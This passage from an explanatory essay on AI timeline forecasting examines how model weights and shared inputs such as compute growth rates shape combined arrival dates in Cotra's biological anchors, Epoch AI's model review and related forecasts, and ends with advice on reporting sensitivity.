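| 80% | 2033.2 | 80% | 1 month |
| 60% | 2035.4 | 63% | 2 months |
| 50% | 2037.8 | 54% | 4 months |
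| 40% | 2043.5 | 45% | 7.5 months |
| 30% | 2048.2 | 37% | 4 months |

The probability of arrival by 2040 falls by 0.87 percentage points for each percentage point of weight moved from A to B. The median arrival date moves slowly within A's hump, quickly across the gap between the humps, and slowly again within B's hump.

The formula for the median is reliable only for small changes in the weights. At a weight of 60 per cent on A, it gives a shift of two months per percentage point, so a change of 20 points would put the median at about 2038.7. The actual median is 2043.5, because the mixture's density falls between the old median and the new one. For a change that large, it is better to recompute the mixture.

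The mixture's 10 and 90 per cent quantiles are less sensitive to the weights than its median. When A's weight falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the median moves by eight years, while the 10 per cent quantile moves by only one, from 2028 to 2029, and the 90 per cent quantile by about three and a half, from 2063 to 2066.6. Someone planning for an early arrival could therefore ignore most of a disagreement about these weights, even though it matters much more for the headline date.

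### Epoch AI's table with other people's weights

The appendix to Epoch AI's review lists the weights each of its eight respondents gave to the five models. Applying some respondents' weights to the models' published probabilities gives the following forecasts, which may be off by a percentage point because the weights are rounded.

| Weights | On biological anchors | On semi-informative priors | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
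|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 7% | 41% | 68% |
| Respondent 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7% | 38% | 65% |
| Respondent 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 7% | 26% | 46% |
| Respondent 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Average of all eight | 0.50 | 0.28 | 6% | 29% | 51% |

Changing which respondent's weights are used barely affects the forecast for 2030, because all five models gave low probabilities for that year. By 2050 the forecasts range from 16 to 41 per cent. Nearly all of that range comes from the weight on biological anchors, since the other four models average only 11 per cent by then. Each extra percentage point of weight on biological anchors raises the 2050 forecast by 0.36 percentage points, and respondents 3 and 5 differ by 69 points in the weight they give it.

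Respondents 1 and 3 get medians well before 2100, and respondents 2 and 5 get medians after it. With the average weights, the combined probability rises by 22 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, or about 0.44 points a year. Moving 0.01 of the weight from semi-informative priors to biological anchors adds 0.58 percentage points to the combined probability for 2100, which by the formula makes the median more than a year earlier. Weights of 0.45 and 0.50 therefore give medians at least six years apart, and it would be hard to justify choosing one weight over the other.

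Epoch AI's published 8, 27 and 54 per cent differ from the last row because of the gamma curves it fitted to the models. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three given points. For example, an exponential curve, the simplest gamma curve, is too high at both ends if it starts in 2023 and matches the biological model's 47 per cent by 2050. It gives 15 per cent by 2030 and 84 per cent by 2100, where the model gave 8 and 78. Fitting the model with half the weight in this way would raise the combined forecast at both ends, as in the published figures. A fit that compromised between the three points would also lower the figure for 2050.

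Epoch AI remarked that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". For the five models with the average weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 24 per cent by 2050 and 51 per cent by 2100, close to the mixture. Averaging the quantiles gives a very different result. The table lists several medians only as lower bounds, such as "after 2100" or "after 3000". If these medians were exactly at their bounds, the average would be 2102, compared with 2089 in the published combination, so the true average must be later than 2102. The semi-informative model gives only 20 per cent by 2100, so its median is probably centuries away, and each extra century adds 28 years to the average.

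A mixture's median hardly changes if the latest forecasts move even later. A model that predicts AI in 2400 and one that predicts it in 3400 both add almost no probability by 2089. An average of quantiles changes a lot, so the choice between the two methods matters most when some models have long tails. Epoch AI found that the choice mattered less for judgment-based forecasts, which disagreed less and had lighter tails.

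### Why the weights on the biological anchors matter less

The hypotheses in Cotra's mixture differ far more in their estimates of computation than Epoch AI's five models differ in their probabilities. Yet Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective reports that keeping only the middle anchor would barely change the estimates from Cotra's model.

This is because the components on each side of the medium horizon have a total weight of 35 per cent. If each anchor stood for a single amount of computation, moving up to 14 points from one side to the other would leave the median at the medium horizon's figure. In the model each anchor covers a range, so the median would move, but not far.

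The formula for the median leads to the same conclusion. Cotra's forecast rises from 8 per cent in 2030 to 47 per cent in 2050, or about 2 points a year. If the density at the median is close to that, moving one point of weight from one anchor to another shifts the median by at most about six months, even if the two anchors disagree completely.

Forecasts for early dates are less stable. The forecast for 2030 is 8 per cent, and moving one percentage point of weight from an anchor that rules out arrival by then to one that makes it certain would raise it to 9 per cent, an increase of an eighth. The lifetime and short horizon anchors supply most of the early probability, so forecasts for the next few years depend a good deal on their weights.

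*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, disputes that the extreme anchors harmlessly cancel out. It compares Cotra with an economist whose forecast of national growth looks sensible on average, but whose low scenario is the return of Christ and whose high scenario is a visit by generous aliens. The two scenarios might cancel, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the rest of the forecast. The equivalent in Cotra's model is the evolution anchor, with its nematode worms. The reply argues that the process that produced the estimates has to be sound, whatever the purpose of averaging them.

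The objection does not affect the arithmetic, and its author concedes that the comparison with the economist is exaggerated. But the objection is correct that a stable median is no evidence that the components are good. If the same faulty reasoning produced all of them, the median would be just as stable but wrong.

Astral Codex Ten also suggests giving less weight to the shortest and longest anchors. It argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out the anchor based on seconds, and that the anchor based on years is unlikely because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns the length of the tasks an AI can complete, not its training horizon, and a network trained mostly on short stretches of experience might still complete long tasks. In any case, removing weight from both ends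 would leave the median in the middle.

### The growth rate that every anchor used

The large error in Cotra's model was in the rate of algorithmic progress, an input that all the anchors shared. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Cotra's estimate was based on an easy task, image classification, although frontier AI was a hard one.

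Sources give different figures for the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten puts expected growth at 3.6-fold a year and actual growth at 10.7-fold. A 2025 update of Tom Davidson's *takeoff model*, which extends Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up its own development, puts them at about 2.5-fold and 12-fold. Cotra's starting rates for prices, spending and algorithms after 2025 also multiply to 2.5-fold. The 3.6-fold figure may include the faster growth in spending that she expected before 2025.

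A simplified calculation shows how the growth rate affects each anchor's arrival date. Effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and grows at a constant rate until it reaches the anchor's median requirement. This ignores the spread within each anchor and Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress.

| Growth a year | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon | Gap between short and long |
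|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2040 | 2049 | 2058 | 18 years |
| 3.6-fold | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 | 13 years |
| 10.7-fold | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | 7 years |

The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart in this table. A later summary of Cotra's report gives medians of 10³² and 10³⁷, which put the arrival dates 9 years apart at 3.6-fold annual growth and 5 years apart at 10.7-fold.

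Correcting the growth rate from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the medium horizon's date forward by about ten years, more than any choice among these three anchors could have done. Putting all the weight on the short horizon but keeping the old growth rate would have given a forecast of 2034, still later than the medium horizon's date at the correct rate.

The reason is that an error in the growth rate rescales the whole wait, while an error in the compute requirement only adds to it or subtracts from it. If an anchor requires R orders of magnitude of growth and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the wait is R/g years. A tenfold error in the requirement changes R by 1, which changes the wait by 1.8 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year. To delay the medium horizon by as much as the growth error did, Cotra would have had to overestimate its requirement by a factor of nearly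 200,000.

Correcting the growth rate g divides every component's wait by the same number, so it divides every quantile of the mixture's wait by that number too, whatever the weights. It also brings the anchors' arrival dates closer together, so the weights matter less after the correction.

According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the new date. The simplified calculation gives a similar result. Raising algorithmic progress from 30 to 200 per cent a year increases overall growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year, and the medium horizon then arrives in 2032 or 2033 instead of 2031.

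Errors in several inputs can partly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* notes that if five factors in an estimate are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five, although the worst case is 32. The errors in Cotra's model did not cancel out this way because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the smaller ones pointed in the same direction as the large one.

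### How much the requirement still matters

The corrected date in Astral Codex Ten's account comes from John Crox's 2025 update, which puts AI capable of automating the whole economy at around 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this date to better growth figures from Epoch AI, but Crox also changed the amount of computation required.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
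|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The rounded date of 2030 comes from a range of scenarios between 2026 and 2035. Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 as the original model's median for artificial general intelligence. Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. He called this the more debatable of the two changes, and it had the larger effect on its own.

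The compute requirement therefore affects the arrival date even in a model of this family. Astral Codex Ten's point about the anchors holds for weights that stay balanced around the same centre. But moving that centre by four orders of magnitude shifts the date by about seven years in the simplified calculation, at 3.6-fold annual growth. A comment on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites a version of Davidson's model with an aggressive median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and a median date of 2033.7 for full automation.

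Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* model also has a different centre. It estimates the requirement from *scaling laws*, which are measured patterns in how AI performance improves with computation, and uses newer data for the other inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70 per cent probability by 2050. Those settings extrapolate past trends and do not represent the considered view of Epoch AI's staff. The requirement and the other inputs both differ from Cotra's, so the earlier date could be due to either or both.

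A cleaner test keeps the anchors and their weights and replaces only the shared inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on existential risk and related subjects. Some of the questions corresponded to inputs of Cotra's model. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into the model, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a resulting median arrival date of about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

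| Shared inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% |

The median superforecaster expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, with the required computation halving every 1.6 years instead of every two to three and a half years. But the superforecasters also expected spending to grow more slowly and the price of computation to fall more slowly, which outweighed the faster improvement in algorithms. Their answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024.

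That last forecast was wrong almost at once, since Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had cost about $50 million in 2022. Hadshar and the institute found it striking that some of the superforecasters' numbers were already inaccurate, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. The 2090 forecast therefore deserves little credence, and the superforecasters did not hold it themselves, since their overall view put transformative AI even later. But it does show how sensitive the model is to the shared inputs. Plausible-looking changes to them moved the median by 40 years, while discarding every anchor but one barely moves it.

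### Reporting a combined forecast

A reader who gets only a combined median can't tell whether it depends on the weights, on an input the models share, or on neither. The forecaster can show this by reporting four more things alongside the median.

The first step is to plot each component's forecast separately. Karnofsky reproduced a chart from Cotra's report that does this, with one curve per anchor showing the probability of transformative AI conditional on that anchor. A reader who trusts one anchor can look up its forecast, and the weights hardly matter at dates where the curves lie close together. The chart should also show the probability, under each component, that transformative AI never arrives, because a curve that stops in 2100 doesn't show this.

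The forecaster should next give the dates and probabilities for a range of weights that people actually hold. Epoch AI's eight sets of weights are a good example because their spread comes from real disagreement. The same table should show both the quantiles and the probabilities by fixed dates. When the median lies in a gap between two groups of models, as it does for A and B at equal weights, it will vary much more with the weights than the probabilities will, so a reader should see both. If the forecaster had any doubt about the method of combination, the table should have a row for the alternative.

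Then leave out each model in turn and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. If model j has weight wⱼ, removing it changes the combined probability by

wⱼ / (1 − wⱼ) × (F(t) − Fⱼ(t))

so a model matters if it has a large weight and disagrees with the mixture. With Epoch AI's average weights, the results are as follows.

| Model left out | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 51% |
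| Biological anchors | 11% | 24% |
| Semi-informative priors | 36% | 63% |
| Phase transitions | 33% | 57% |
| Insights | 29% | 52% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% | 50% |

The forecast depends mostly on the biological anchors model, without which the probability of arrival by 2050 falls by almost two thirds. The insight and brain emulation models have little effect, except that removing brain emulation lowers the probability by 2100 to just under 50 per cent and so moves the median past the end of the century. Near-duplicate models should be left out together, because if only one is removed, part of its weight passes to the others and the group looks less important than it is.

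To test the assumptions that the models share, which leaving models out does not do, the forecaster has to list the inputs that every component uses, change each one in all the components at once, and recompute the mixture. The changes must be large enough to include surprising values, and the range should be widest for the inputs the forecaster has researched least. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast and a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the model still gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those most people in the field now expect.

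A single table can show how sensitive the combined arrival date is to the weights and to an input the models share, with the weights across the top and the input down the side. Suppose that A and B both depend on the growth rate of effective compute, and that doubling this rate halves the time from the start of 2027 to every arrival date they forecast.

| Median date | A 60%, B 40% | A 50%, B 50% | A 40%, B 60% |
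|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as assumed | 2035.4 | 2037.8 | 2043.5 |
| Growth twice as fast | 2031.2 | 2032.4 | 2035.2 |

The combined arrival dates from the three sets of weights span eight years at the assumed growth rate and four years at the faster rate. If a forecaster thinks both growth rates are plausible, time spent on the growth rate is about as useful here as the same time spent on the weights, and it would be far more useful if the models agreed with each other.
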